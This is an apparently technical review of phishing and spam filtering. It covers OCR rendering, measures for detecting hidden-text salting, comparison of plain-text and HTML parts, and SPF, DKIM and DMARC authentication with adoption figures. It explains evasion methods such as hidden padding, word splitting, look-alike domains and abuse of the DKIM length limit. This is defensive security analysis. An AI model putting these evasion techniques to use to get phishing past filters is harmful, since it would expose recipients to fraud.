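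Recognising the brand isn't enough to show that a message is genuine. If an attacker copies a bank's real notification exactly and changes only the address behind the button, the two screenshots are identical. A classifier that receives only the screenshot must treat both emails the same way, so it either misses the phishing email or blocks the real one. The filter needs evidence from outside the screenshot, such as who sent the message and where the button leads. The screenshot is still useful because the filter can use it to identify which company's domains to expect.

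### The VBSF experiment

Hossary and Tomasin tested a complete filter of this kind, called VBSF (visual-based spam filter). It renders each email and extracts the text with Tesseract. Two classifiers process the text, one using naive Bayes and the other a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the words. A neural network called VGG-19 classifies the rendered image. A final classifier combines the three results using logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each one.

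The data consisted of 4,009 legitimate and 3,800 spam emails, mostly from two public collections, Enron and SpamAssassin. Before testing the complete filter, Hossary and Tomasin trained six types of text classifier on the original HTML files and on the text that OCR extracted.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the source | Accuracy on OCR text |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 94% | 96% |
| Decision tree | 95% | 97% |
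| Logistic regression | 96% | 97% |
| Support vector machine | 80% | 96% |
| AdaBoost | 96% | 96% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 89% | 91% |

The support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates the two kinds of email, improved by 16 percentage points. No other classifier gained more than two, and AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules, did not improve. Support vector machines usually perform about as well as logistic regression on text, so the 80% may be due to poor settings. The typical gain of one or two points is a better estimate of what OCR contributed.

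Even that gain may have little to do with hidden text. Hossary and Tomasin ran the ordinary classifiers directly on the HTML files. If those files still contained tags, some of the improvement could have come from removing the markup, which a simple text extractor can do without a browser. A fairer comparison would also have run the ordinary classifiers on text from a good cleaner.

The complete system was 98.3% accurate. Hossary and Tomasin also report a "false positive rate" of 1.2% and a "false negative rate" of 0.5%. These two figures and the accuracy add up to exactly 100%, as do the corresponding figures for the two other versions of the final classifier. They therefore appear to be shares of all messages, whereas a false positive rate normally means the share of legitimate messages that the filter flags. If the test emails had the same mix as the whole collection, the usual rates would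 be

$$\frac{1.2\%}{4009/7809} \approx 2.3\% \qquad \frac{0.5\%}{3800/7809} \approx 1.0\%$$

The filter would then flag about one legitimate message in 43 (2.3%), which is far too many for a mail provider. In SpamAssassin's test from about 2004, treating every message that scored above 0.30 as spam would have missed the same share of spam, about 1.0%, and flagged about 0.8% of legitimate messages. The two tests used different mail, so they don't prove that the older classifier was better, but VBSF's accuracy is less impressive than it first appears.

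The experiment also provides little evidence about attacks. Hossary and Tomasin modified only a few samples, for example by splitting words with HTML comments or adding harmless words. Most of these misled existing classifiers, but the paper doesn't report VBSF's results on them separately. It also didn't test attackers who adapted to VBSF by disguising text from OCR or using visible padding. The experiment does show that a filter can classify rendered messages about as accurately as ordinary text. A convincing test of VBSF's resistance to hidden text would need thousands of padded emails and an attacker who knew how the system worked.

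### Speed and cost

Drawing a page and reading the picture with OCR takes much more computation than stripping tags. *The medium or the message* (2006) said that common OCR filters needed a lot of computation and were not very accurate. In 2024, Betts and colleagues still doubted that OCR was suitable for filtering mail in real time. Two years later, Microsoft wrote that the filter in its email-security product, Defender for Office 365, can take a picture of a message, extract the visible text with OCR and analyse it. At least one very large provider therefore considers the method practical for some of its mail.

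Neither Betts and colleagues nor Microsoft published a time or cost per message, and Microsoft did not say what share of messages goes through OCR. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* describes screenshots as cheap to produce at scale, but taking the screenshot is only part of the work. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues reported 2 milliseconds per English email, which covers converting the extracted text to numbers and choosing a topic, but not rendering or OCR.

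Suppose a provider receives 100 million messages a day, and rendering and OCR together take one second on one processor core per message. The provider would need about 1,160 cores running constantly, and more at busy times. If it rendered only 5% of the messages, it would need about 58. The one-second figure is an assumption, and the number of cores needed is proportional to it.

Fumera and colleagues proposed two ways to reduce the processing. The filter can store each image's text with a signature of the image to avoid processing identical copies again. This saves a lot of processing when a campaign sends the same picture to many people, but an attacker can defeat exact matching by changing a few pixels in each copy. The filter can also run checks that need less computation first and use OCR only if they don't reliably show whether a message is legitimate.

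The second proposal is vulnerable to hidden text. Padding can make the quick checks classify a phishing email as legitimate with high confidence, and the filter would then never render it. Biggio and colleagues suggested the safer rule of using OCR on every message that the other checks haven't already identified as spam. Padded emails would then go through OCR, but so would all legitimate mail, and the filter would save much less computation.

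A provider could instead choose which messages to render by their structure, whatever their score. It could render those that contain a lot of hidden text, invisible characters inside words, or large images with few words, particularly if the sender is new to the recipient. An attacker can't avoid this rule by padding a message with hidden text, because that makes the message more likely to qualify. The rule still relies on a cleaner detecting hidden content, so the provider should also render a small random sample of the remaining mail to find methods that the cleaner misses.

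## Comparing the visible text with the hidden text

A filter can compare the text that appears when a message is rendered with the text extracted from its source. A difference between the two is evidence in itself, whatever the extra words are. A classifier that reads only the source would count the friendly choir note in the invented bank's phishing email in the email's favor. If the comparison shows that the recipient can't see the note, it becomes a reason for suspicion, because few honest senders include friendly notes that only software will read.

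The comparison works however the sender hid the text. *PhantomLint* (2025), which describes a tool that searches PDF and HTML documents for instructions hidden from people, argues that detection must not depend on the hiding method, because attackers keep finding new ones. Comparison also makes heavy padding easier to detect. In the earlier naive Bayes example, 200 harmless words lowered the score from +6 to −4, but they would also create a difference of 200 words between the two versions. Less padding would create a smaller difference but also have less effect on the classifier. eSecurity Planet's article on the 2026 gift-card campaign, *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, advises organisations to look for such differences.

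### Jaccard distance

The simplest measure treats each version as a set of words, ignoring order and repetition. If $S$ is the set of words in the source and $V$ the set of visible words, the Jaccard distance is one minus the number of words they share divided by the number of words in either:

$$d(S,V) = 1 - \frac{|S \cap V|}{|S \cup V|}$$

It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

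If a padded phishing email displays 12 different words and its source contains 48, including those 12, the distance is 1 − 12/48 = 0.75. When the source contains every visible word, the distance is the share of the source's different words that are hidden, so it exceeds 0.5 only if the hidden words outnumber the visible ones. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) gives an example with a 20-word lure inside a 400-word story, which would score even higher. If the story had 200 different words and shared none with the lure, the distance would be 200/220, or about 0.91.

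Word splitting has a much smaller effect. Suppose a message displays 60 different words and the attacker has split two of them in half. The source contains the 58 intact words and four fragments. The two versions share 58 words and contain 64 between them, so the distance is 6/64, or about 0.09. Two split words can still greatly affect a classifier's result. In the earlier example, splitting "locked" alone removed more than half of the evidence against the message.

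The next table adds some harmless and awkward cases. It assumes that the hidden words appear nowhere in the visible text.

| Message | Shared words | Words in either version | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 visible words, 36 hidden words | 12 | 48 | 0.75 |
| 60 visible words, two of them split in half | 58 | 64 | 0.09 |
| 60 visible words, three of them misread by OCR | 57 | 63 | 0.10 |
| 300-word newsletter with a 10-word hidden preview | 300 | 310 | 0.03 |
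| 30-word notification with a 10-word hidden preview | 30 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 60 visible words, one harmless word hidden 200 times | 60 | 61 | 0.02 |

Three OCR errors produce a slightly larger distance than two split words, so a limit low enough to catch the split words would also flag ordinary messages that OCR misread. The same preview sentence barely affects the comparison in a long newsletter but makes a short notification look suspicious.

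The last row shows that attackers can keep the distance low by repeating one effective word, because all the repetitions add only one member to the set. Counting repetitions would raise the distance to 200/260, or about 0.77. But it would also raise the distance for a newsletter with separate phone and computer layouts from 0 to about 0.5, because the hidden layout repeats every word.

A filter can learn more by checking which words differ. Padding adds words only to the source, while word splitting and OCR errors also leave words that appear only in the displayed version, such as "funding". Splitting is the likely explanation if two neighbouring pieces of the source join to form the displayed word, or if deleting a few letters from a source word produces it, as when "accornount" becomes "account". An OCR error more often swaps one letter for another. A single split inside a bank's name is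 much stronger evidence than a distance of 0.09 alone.

### Tolerant overlap and compression

To cope with small errors, the tolerant overlap coefficient counts two words as shared if their edit distance is below a limit. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into the other. If the limit allows one change, three OCR errors of one letter each no longer count as differences. The fragments "fun" and "ding" still do, because they are four and three changes away from "funding".

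Betts and colleagues point out that the measure misses any word splitting that stays within the tolerance. If the filter's software keeps "funding" as one token with an invisible character inside it, the split word is only one change from the original and counts as a match. A large tolerance also makes unrelated short words match.

An overlap coefficient conventionally divides the number of shared words by the size of the smaller set. In the padding example, the smaller set is the 12 visible words, which all appear in the source, so the result is 12/12, the same as for identical texts. To detect padding, the filter has to divide by the size of the larger set, which gives 12/48.

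A third measure uses compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No program can calculate this exactly for every text, but the size of the text after ordinary compression is a usable substitute. Compression programs of the Lempel-Ziv type replace repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so a second text adds little to the total if it repeats the first. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of text $x$, and $xy$ is the two texts joined together, the normalised compression distance is

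$$\frac{C(xy) - \min(C(x), C(y))}{\max(C(x), C(y))}$$

Suppose the visible text compresses to 400 bytes, the source text to 1,600 and the two together to 1,650. The distance is (1,650 − 400)/1,600, or about 0.78. If the source contained nothing extra, both texts would compress to 400 bytes and the pair to perhaps 420, for a distance of 0.05.

The result depends on the compression program. *Clustering with Compression for the Historian* reports a distance of 0.97, instead of something near 0, between a text of about 39,000 words and itself. The program, gzip, looks for repetition only within the previous 32 kilobytes, so it missed that the second copy repeated the first. Few emails contain that much text. A more common problem is that compression depends on word order, and CSS can display words in a different order from the source. Betts and colleagues chose Jaccard distance partly for this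 reason.

### Detecting tricks that the filter doesn't know

The idea of using such measures to find hidden text goes back at least to *Detecting known and new salting tricks in unwanted emails* by Bergholz, Paaß and colleagues (2008). Their software simulated what a recipient would perceive, taking known hiding tricks into account. They then compared this prediction, rather than the raw source, with the text that OCR extracted from the rendered message.

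An email that uses only known tricks should produce two matching texts, because the simulation has already removed the hidden words. A large difference suggests a trick that the simulation doesn't handle, or an OCR failure. Bergholz and colleagues trained a classifier on differences in length, measures resembling edit distance, and compressed size. According to Betts and colleagues, the classifier was trained on emails with labelled tricks and then detected emails with a "new" one. The abstract reports "a high level of accuracy" in simulations but gives no detection rate or false positive rate. The result therefore supports the principle but doesn't show how the method would perform on live mail.

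A current provider could use the same design to check its cleaner. It would clean every message, render a small sample and compare the cleaned text with the OCR text. Developers could then examine the messages with large differences to find hiding methods the cleaner misses.

### The Auckland study

Betts and colleagues made this comparison on a much larger scale. They started with 8,255,071 emails from Bruce Guenter's Spam Archive, which contains 8,419,559 messages from 1998 to 2024, stored exactly as the mail server received them. They then removed any whose two versions might be impossible to compare.

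| Reason for removal | Emails removed | Emails left |
|---|---|---|
| No HTML to display | 4,955,370 | 3,299,701 |
| Images on a remote server | 1,260,292 | 2,039,409 |
| Not in English | 662,705 | 1,376,704 |
| Encoding errors | 34,732 | 1,341,972 |
| Special comments for Microsoft programs | 134,686 | 1,207,286 |

For each remaining email, the researchers produced one list of words with their tag-stripping extractor (the "Mail Filter View") and another with OCR (the "Recipient View"). They grouped the emails by year, length and Jaccard distance and drew 1,483 from across the groups, so that the sample included unusual messages as well as typical ones. They discarded 499 because of errors in language detection or processing and inspected the other 984 by hand. Software highlighted the differences between the lists, and the researchers checked the source to decide whether each difference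 came from hidden text or an OCR mistake.

The mean Jaccard distance was 0.22 for the 370 emails with hidden text and 0.07 for the 614 without. Since the second group had no hidden text, its distance presumably comes from OCR errors and differences in how the two methods divide words. The worked example of word splitting has a distance of 0.09, only slightly above the mean for emails without hidden text.

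| Type of hidden text | Emails | Without another type |
|---|---|---|
| Added paragraphs | 214 | 171 |
| Disrupted words | 186 | 139 |
| Inserted words | 23 | 8 |

| Hiding method | Emails | Without another method |
|---|---|---|
| Font colour | 264 | 90 |
| Font size | 218 | 40 |
| Text position, including `display:none` | 97 | 11 |
| Table manipulation | 63 | 6 |
| Other | 33 | 14 |

More than half of the 370 emails combined several hiding methods. Text hidden only by its colour still leaves a blank space, so attackers often made it tiny as well.

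The distance differs between two emails that the paper reproduces. One from 2007 displays 14 words asking the recipient to click a link, and its source adds white text apparently copied from an advertisement for a programming book. Counting the words printed in the paper gives a distance of about 0.85. The other, a mortgage offer from 2004, has stray letters inside roughly half of its visible words, and its distance is about 0.7. Comparison can therefore detect word splitting on this scale, but an attacker who splits only the two or three most incriminating words is much harder to detect.

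Hidden text appeared in 37.6% of the sample, but this figure doesn't measure how common hidden text is, because a rare group in the archive could contribute as many emails as a common one. The same selection affects the two means. The means also don't show how much the two groups overlap, which a developer would need to know to choose a limit.

The sample contained no legitimate mail, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate. A newsletter with a hidden preview sentence would count as an email with hidden text in this study, and the results don't show how many such newsletters a given limit would flag.

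Emails with heavy padding may be under-represented. Most of the 499 discarded emails had large distances, which can result from either a processing failure or a long hidden passage. The researchers also left out the longest 5% of emails because they were difficult to render, and padding makes emails longer. The manual check could miss hidden text too, because if OCR read faint text that a person would overlook, the text appeared in both lists and left no difference to inspect.

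The emails are between 8 and 23 years old, and Chromium may not display an email from 2004 the way mail programs did then. The study is good evidence about the kinds of hidden text attackers have used and how useful comparison is for finding them, but its counts are a poor guide to phishing in 2026.

### Comparing the plain-text and HTML parts

A filter can also compare an email's HTML part with its plain-text part without rendering either. The two parts differed in 21% of the phishing emails that Dalmiere and colleagues examined.

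OrangeAssassin's *Body Eval*, a documentation page for an open-source filter modelled on SpamAssassin, lists two rules that compare an email's plain-text and HTML parts. According to a copy of the code on Code Climate, a software-quality website, the filter collects the words of each part separately. The first rule matches if at least 99% of the HTML part's words are missing from the plain text. This is very strict, since even unrelated English texts share words like "the" and "to". If the HTML part has fewer than 100 different words, a single shared word can stop the rule from matching. An attacker can also evade this rule by copying the visible message into the plain-text part and adding padding after it. The second rule is better suited to that case, because it matches if the plain text has more than three times as many words as the HTML.

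Rspamd's rule for differing parts, R_PARTS_DIFFER, is more gradual. It adds nothing until half of the words differ, then adds more as the difference grows, up to one point. Messages of 30 words or fewer get half as much, because a few words can make a large difference to a short text.

Newsletters fail this check when their senders neglect the plain-text part. A sender may write a 300-word HTML version but leave the plain-text part as "Open this newsletter in your browser", or forget to replace last month's text. Nearly all the words then differ, so Rspamd's rule adds almost its full point to a legitimate message. The comparison can't distinguish neglect from deception, which is a good reason to keep the penalty small. A filter could reduce the problem by ignoring short, standard requests to open a browser, but an out-of-date newsletter would still look like a decoy.

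The Rspamd rules in *fuzzy_html_phishing.lua* (Stakhov, 2025) instead compare a message's text and HTML separately with those of messages already on file. They use fuzzy hashes, fingerprints that still match after small changes. If the text matches a known message but the HTML doesn't, someone may have copied a genuine email and altered its links. Familiar HTML with new text is normal for newsletters because they reuse a template.

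Attackers can keep a filter from comparing a message's plain-text and HTML parts by sending only HTML. Rspamd adds just 0.2 points to the spam score of such a message, because many legitimate senders do the same.

### Blocking a message or adding to its score

Whether a mismatch justifies blocking depends mainly on how often legitimate messages have one. Bayes' rule shows why. Let $M$ stand for a malicious message, $L$ for a legitimate one and $D$ for a mismatch large enough for the filter to flag:

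$$P(M \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(D \mid M)\,P(M) + P(D \mid L)\,P(L)}$$

Suppose that 2% of the messages reaching this check are malicious, and that 20% of those have a mismatch. If 5% of legitimate messages also have one, the probability that a flagged message is malicious is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.02}{0.20 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.075$$

More than nine out of ten flagged messages would be legitimate, even though a mismatch is four times as common in malicious mail. The table repeats the calculation for 100,000 messages, changing only how often legitimate mail has a mismatch. All of these figures are assumptions.

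| Share of legitimate mail with a mismatch | Legitimate messages flagged | Malicious messages flagged | Chance that a flagged message is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,900 | 400 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 490 | 400 | 45% |
| 0.05% | 49 | 400 | 89% |
| 0.005% | about 5 | 400 | 99% |

In the third row, where blocking may look reasonable, the provider would lose one legitimate message in 2,000 to this rule alone. In SpamAssassin's test from about 2004, the classifier marked about one legitimate message in 20,000 as spam. The rule would match that rate only if mismatches were as rare in legitimate mail as they are in the last row.

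Even when mismatches are far too common to justify blocking, they can still contribute to a score. In the first row, a mismatch multiplies the odds that a message is malicious by 20%/5%, or 4. If the other evidence leaves the odds even, the mismatch raises the probability from 50% to 80%. On the naive Bayes scale, it would add log 4, or about 1.4. In the last row, it would add log 4,000, or about 8.3, which outweighs most other evidence.

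No published study gives a reliable figure for the first column. Cisco Talos's comparison used only messages that customers had reclassified, so it can't provide one. A provider therefore has to measure the rate on its own mail, and should measure each kind of mismatch separately. A neglected plain-text part probably belongs near the top of the table, and hidden letters inside a bank's name may belong near the bottom.

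Lioma, Moens and colleagues (2008), in *Anticipating hidden text salting in Emails*, used hidden-text tricks as the only evidence for classifying emails as phishing and reported an F-measure above 90%. That score is possible only if most of the phishing emails in the test contained such tricks and few of the other emails did, which may not be true of a provider's mail. Bergholz, de Beer and colleagues later combined signs of hidden text with the topic of the message, its links and any embedded logos. This combination outperformed other published methods for classifying phishing emails when tested on a large collection that included legitimate mail.

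A filter that combines signals has to avoid counting the same fact repeatedly. One hidden paragraph can trigger a rule for tiny text, increase the Jaccard distance and make the HTML part differ from the plain text. If each of these signals multiplied the odds of spam by 4 and the filter treated them as independent, the paragraph would multiply the odds by 64. A newsletter with an unusually long hidden preview could then end up in the spam folder.

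Finding no mismatch is very weak evidence that a message is safe. With the figures from the first row, it lowers the probability that the message is malicious only from 2% to 1.7%, because four out of five malicious messages have no mismatch.

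## What sender authentication proves

A filter can check who sent a message as well as what it contains. The original email protocols let a sender put any address in the From line, so the phishing email impersonating the invented bank displays `help@bank.example` because the attacker typed it there. SPF, DKIM and DMARC help a receiving server detect this forgery. All three rely on records that a domain's owner publishes in the DNS (Domain Name System), the public directory computers use to look up domain names.

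### SPF and DKIM

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the server that delivers the message. A domain's owner publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026, *From Matrix to Metrics*). The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the envelope sender and checks whether the connecting server's address is on it, but SPF does not check the From line.

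DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to a message. The sending server calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the body, then signs it and some of the header fields, including the From line, with a private key. The signature names a domain, and the receiving server gets the matching public key from that domain's DNS records. If the signature is valid, nobody has changed the signed parts since the domain's server signed them. But the owner of any domain can sign any message, so a valid signature alone doesn't show that the bank approved this one.

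### DMARC and alignment

DMARC stands for Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance. It connects the results of SPF and DKIM to the address that the recipient sees. Its central requirement is alignment, which means that the domain SPF or DKIM verified must match the domain in the From line. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, set out the receiving server's steps:

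1. Take the domain from the From line.
2. Look in the DNS for a DMARC record that covers this domain. If there is none, DMARC doesn't apply.
3. Collect the domains that SPF and DKIM verified.
4. Check whether each of them aligns with the From domain.
5. Pass the message if at least one does, and otherwise fail it.

Suppose the attacker owns `mailer.example`, the domain in the phishing email's envelope sender. The attacker has listed the sending server in that domain's SPF record and signed the message with its key. The receiving server records the results in a header field:

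```
Authentication-Results: mx.recipient.example;
  spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=mailer.example;
  dkim=pass header.d=mailer.example;
  dmarc=fail header.from=bank.example
```

SPF and DKIM both pass, but only for `mailer.example`. Since that doesn't match `bank.example`, DMARC fails. (A filter should trust this header only if its own organisation's server added it, because a sender can include a fake one.)

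The table compares this email with three genuine messages from the bank. All four have `bank.example` in the From line.

| Message | Domain SPF verified | Domain DKIM verified | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | `mailer.example` | `mailer.example` | Fail |
| Newsletter from a mailing company, signed for the bank | `newsletters.example` | `bank.example` | Pass |
| Same newsletter, signed only for the mailing company | `newsletters.example` | `newsletters.example` | Fail |
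| Unsigned statement from the bank's own server | `mail.bank.example` | None | Pass if alignment is relaxed |

The third message is legitimate but fails because the bank hasn't set up its signature. Whether the fourth passes depends on the type of alignment the bank chose. Relaxed alignment accepts any two domains that belong to the same organisational domain, here `bank.example`, while strict alignment requires them to be identical. Herr and Levine report that relaxed alignment is enough for nearly all domain owners.

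The DMARC record also contains the owner's policy for messages that fail. "None" means the owner expresses no preference, "quarantine" means the owner considers them suspicious, and "reject" means the owner considers every failure a clear sign of unauthorised use. The receiving server makes the final decision on how to handle them.

Herr and Levine's RFC 9989 is the current version of DMARC. The IETF published it in May 2026 as a Proposed Standard, replacing a 2015 document that was only informational. The basic check is the same, but some settings have changed. Domain owners could previously apply their policy to a percentage of failing messages, but Länge and colleagues point out that an attacker could overcome this by sending more emails. The new version replaces the percentage with a test mode. It also lets owners set a policy for subdomains that don't exist, such as `refunds.bank.example`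 if the bank never created it.

### Why padding cannot change the result

None of these checks depends on the message's wording. If the attacker hides 200 harmless words in the phishing email before signing it, the naive Bayes score in the earlier example falls from +6 to −4, but the results header stays the same and DMARC still fails. Word splitting and hidden instructions make no difference either, and the server doesn't have to decide whether a person could read pale blue text on a pale blue background.

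Padding can still outweigh an authentication failure if the filter only adds points for it to a score. If a DMARC failure added 3 points in that example, the padded email would score −1 and the filter would accept it. Authentication fully protects against padding only if the filter can block a message for failing, whatever its text, but legitimate mail sometimes fails too.

### Four senders

Herr and Levine stress that a DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain. It implies no judgement about the message or the owner. If four attackers send the same padded phishing email in different ways, only one of them should fail:

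| Attacker | Address in the From line | DMARC |
|---|---|---|
| Forger of the bank's domain | `help@bank.example` | Fail |
| Owner of a newly registered look-alike domain | `help@bank-support.example` | Pass |
| Customer of a reputable mailing service | `news@garden-offers.example` | Pass |
| Thief using a stolen account | `maria@university.example` | Pass |

The forger fails only if the bank has published a DMARC record and the receiving server checks it correctly. *Split Alignment* (Hamza, Jonker and colleagues, 2026) reports critical bugs in the DMARC checks of four major email services. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, reports that some mail servers don't verify the sender again after a message has passed through an outside gateway, so they treat a forged message as safe because it arrives from a trusted machine. Herr and Levine warn that many SPF records cover very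 large ranges of addresses. If the bank's record does, a forger who can send from one of those addresses may pass.

An attacker's email from the look-alike domain `bank-support.example` passes DMARC because the attacker controls that domain. DMARC doesn't compare names for similarity, and it ignores the display name, so `Example Bank <news@garden-offers.example>` can pass as well. IRONSCALES, an email-security company, described a phishing email that warned employees of a marine-electronics company about a full mailbox. The email passed DKIM and DMARC for the attacker's own domain, which was about three weeks old.

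Mail from a mailing service's customers passes authentication because the service is set up to authenticate it. Cloudflare reports that attackers frequently use services such as Amazon SES and SendGrid for phishing. The loan campaign that split words with tag characters also went through a mailing service. In another case from IRONSCALES, a fake Microsoft document notification sent through Amazon SES passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Microsoft 365 scored it as junk but still delivered it to the inbox.

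An attacker who sends phishing from a stolen account can pass sender authentication because the message comes from the account's real mail system. IRONSCALES's *The Phishing Link Lived on a Domain That Didn't Exist* describes an attacker who used a student's account at a Russian technical university to send phishing to an American school district. The email passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. DMARC verifies only the domain, so it can't detect that someone else is using the student's address.

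These three cases come from a company that sells protection against such emails, so they are evidence that the methods work but not of how common the methods are.

DMARC and other checks can cover each other's gaps. *PiMRef* (2025) presents a detector that compares the identity claimed in a message with the sender's domain. It can catch an email that claims to be from the bank but comes from `garden-offers.example`. It would miss an exact forgery of `bank.example`, because the claimed identity matches the domain, so it relies on DMARC for that case.

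### Hidden text under a valid signature

DKIM signs the source of the body rather than its rendered appearance, so the hash covers hidden text, CSS, comments and the plain-text version as well as the visible text. A valid signature from `bank-support.example` therefore confirms that a hidden note about choir practice has not changed since the attacker's server signed it.

IRONSCALES found a banking-themed phishing email that used CSS to hide characters in its link text. The email passed DMARC through a DKIM signature from an old domain, while SPF returned "none" for the server that delivered it. IRONSCALES considers this combination suspicious in itself, though an ordinary mailing company could also produce it if the sender had not set up SPF.

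A valid signature can still help a filter that finds hidden text. It shows that the text was in the message when the domain signed it and wasn't added later by a forwarding server, so the filter can hold the signing domain responsible for it.

A filter has to check the DKIM signature before it cleans the message. In the message body, DKIM's tolerant mode ignores only differences in spaces and tabs, and empty lines at the end, so removing one zero-width space changes the hash. If a company's mail gateway strips hidden text and delivers the cleaned message, any server that checks the signature afterwards will find it invalid.

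DKIM also has an optional length limit. The sender specifies how many bytes of the body to hash, and anything after them is unsigned. The limit is meant to let a mailing list add a footer without breaking the signature.

Suppose the bank signs only the first 20,000 bytes of a newsletter that consists of a single HTML part. Someone who obtains a copy could add phishing text at the end and send it to other people. The signature would still be valid, and DMARC would pass for `bank.example`. The genuine newsletter would act as padding, which the added HTML could hide with CSS. Senders can prevent this by signing the whole body. A filter can disregard the signature if anything follows the signed part.

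### Forwarding and mailing lists

Some legitimate messages fail authentication because another server handles them on the way. Suppose a bank emails a customer at `jones@alumni.example`, which forwards everything to another mailbox. The final server receives the message from the alumni server, whose IP address isn't in the bank's SPF record, so SPF usually fails. The DKIM signature normally stays valid because simple forwarding doesn't change the signed content.

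A mailing list often adds a footer or puts its name in the subject line, which breaks the author's DKIM signature. It also usually sends the message with its own envelope address, so SPF passes for the list's domain, which doesn't align with the author's.

| Route of a message signed by the author's domain | SPF | Author's DKIM signature | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct delivery | Pass, aligned | Valid | Pass |
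| Forwarding without changes | Usually fails | Valid | Pass |
| Mailing list that adds a footer | Pass for the list, not aligned | Invalid | Fail |
| Mailing list that adds a footer and replaces the From address | Pass for the list, aligned | Invalid | Pass for the list's domain |

If the author's domain has a reject policy, receiving servers may refuse the list's messages. The list software may then mark the subscribers' addresses as invalid and remove them from the list.

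List operators worked around this by replacing the From address, as in the last row, so `bob@example.com` might become `bob=example.com@user.somelist.example`. Herr and Levine call such workarounds "far from ideal" but firmly established. The receiving server can then no longer check Bob's domain with DMARC and has to rely on the list to have done so.

Another repair, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), does not change the From line. Each server that handles the message records its authentication results and signs that record. The final server can then check that the message passed before the mailing list changed it, if it trusts the list server's record. According to Herr and Levine, neither ARC nor any similar method was widely used when the new standard came out. ARC also passed for the phishing email from the stolen student account, because that email came from the university's system.

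The new standard forbids receiving servers to reject a message solely because of the domain's reject policy. They have to consider other evidence, such as the domain's usual sending patterns or the message's content. If they have none, they should treat the policy as quarantine. Herr and Levine doubt that this advice will change much, because few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail.

The rule protects mailing lists but can let padding influence the filter again. If a filter uses a content classifier to decide whether a DMARC failure is harmless, a forger can add hidden text copied from a real mailing list to make the failure look like a forwarding problem. It is safer to base this decision on the message's route, such as whether the message came from a server that the recipient's lists normally use.

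### Bulk-sender rules and adoption

In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending 5,000 or more emails a day to their users would have to use DMARC. Länge and colleagues report that Yahoo's requirement began in February 2024 and Google's in June, and that Microsoft introduced a similar one in May 2025. Senders need SPF, DKIM and a valid DMARC record. Without them, their messages may go to the spam folder or be refused. A DMARC policy of "none" is enough, although Microsoft recommends "reject".

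These rules make legitimate mail easier to identify, but they don't require domain owners to request action against forgeries. An attacker with a look-alike domain can also comply by publishing the required records.

Länge and colleagues checked the DMARC records of the 100,000 most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. The table shows their results for 1 April.

| DMARC record | Share of domains |
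|---|---|
| None found | 44.4% |
| Invalid | 0.6% |
| No action requested for forgeries of the main domain, its subdomains or both | 28.1% |
| Action requested for only a percentage of forgeries | 1.0% |
| At least quarantine for all forgeries | 11.2% |
| Reject for all forgeries | 14.7% |

Only 25.9% of the domains asked receivers to act against every forgery. The share with a DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4% by December. The researchers recommend "reject" with reporting as the goal for every domain, and 14.8% had reached it by December. But Herr and Levine advise against "reject" for domains whose users post to mailing lists.

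*Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF about as widespread in a much larger sample, on 56.5% of 12 million domains. Some of those domains send no email and use SPF to indicate this to receivers.

Counting messages instead of domains gives much higher figures, presumably because a few large senders account for most mail. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 89.3% of the messages scanned by Cloudflare's email-security service in the third quarter of 2026 passed DMARC, up from 87.5% a year earlier. The share from domains without a policy fell from 6.5% to 5.3%. This fall could reflect late compliance with the bulk-sender rules, which all three companies already had in force at the start of the period, or a longer trend.

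*The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the share of US federal civilian agencies using DMARC rose from about 14% to more than 91% within 18 months of a 2017 directive that required them to adopt it and move to a reject policy.

### How much phishing passes

The best academic measurement uses fairly old data. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) drew on billions of emails sent to organisations. In January 2020, 10.4% of the phishing emails and fewer than half of the legitimate ones passed DMARC, and the figures were similar a year later. Authentication results were the least important features for telling the two groups apart. The dataset contained few phishing emails from large providers such as Gmail and Outlook, whose mail would normally pass, so the true share of phishing emails that passed may have been higher even then.

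More recent figures come from security companies:

| Source | Phishing emails sampled | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* | Sent to organisations, January 2020 | DMARC | 10.4% |
| Darktrace (2026) | 32 million detected at its customers in 2025 | DMARC | 70% |
| Group-IB's *Inbox intelligence* | Detected by its product in the first half of 2026 | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | 27% |

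The two companies' figures differ partly because they counted different things. An email can pass DMARC with either SPF or DKIM, so fewer emails pass all three checks than pass DMARC alone. The samples also differ, because some of Darktrace's customers use other filters, which may reject many forged emails before Darktrace's product examines them. The remaining emails would then have an unusually high pass rate.

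DMARC failure rates can vary widely depending on which emails are sampled. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* reports that 46% of 450 million emails failed DMARC, while the failure rate in TechnologyChecker's figures for the third quarter of 2026 was 5.5%. Both sets of data come from Cloudflare, but they almost certainly cover different kinds of mail.

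TechnologyChecker's figures also give a rough minimum for the share of malicious messages that pass DMARC. In the second quarter of 2026, 14.7% of scanned messages were malicious, but only 12.7% failed DMARC or came from a domain without a policy. If both percentages cover the same messages, at least 2% of all messages were malicious and passed, which is about 13% of the malicious ones. The real share is probably much higher, since some of the messages that didn't pass must have been legitimate.

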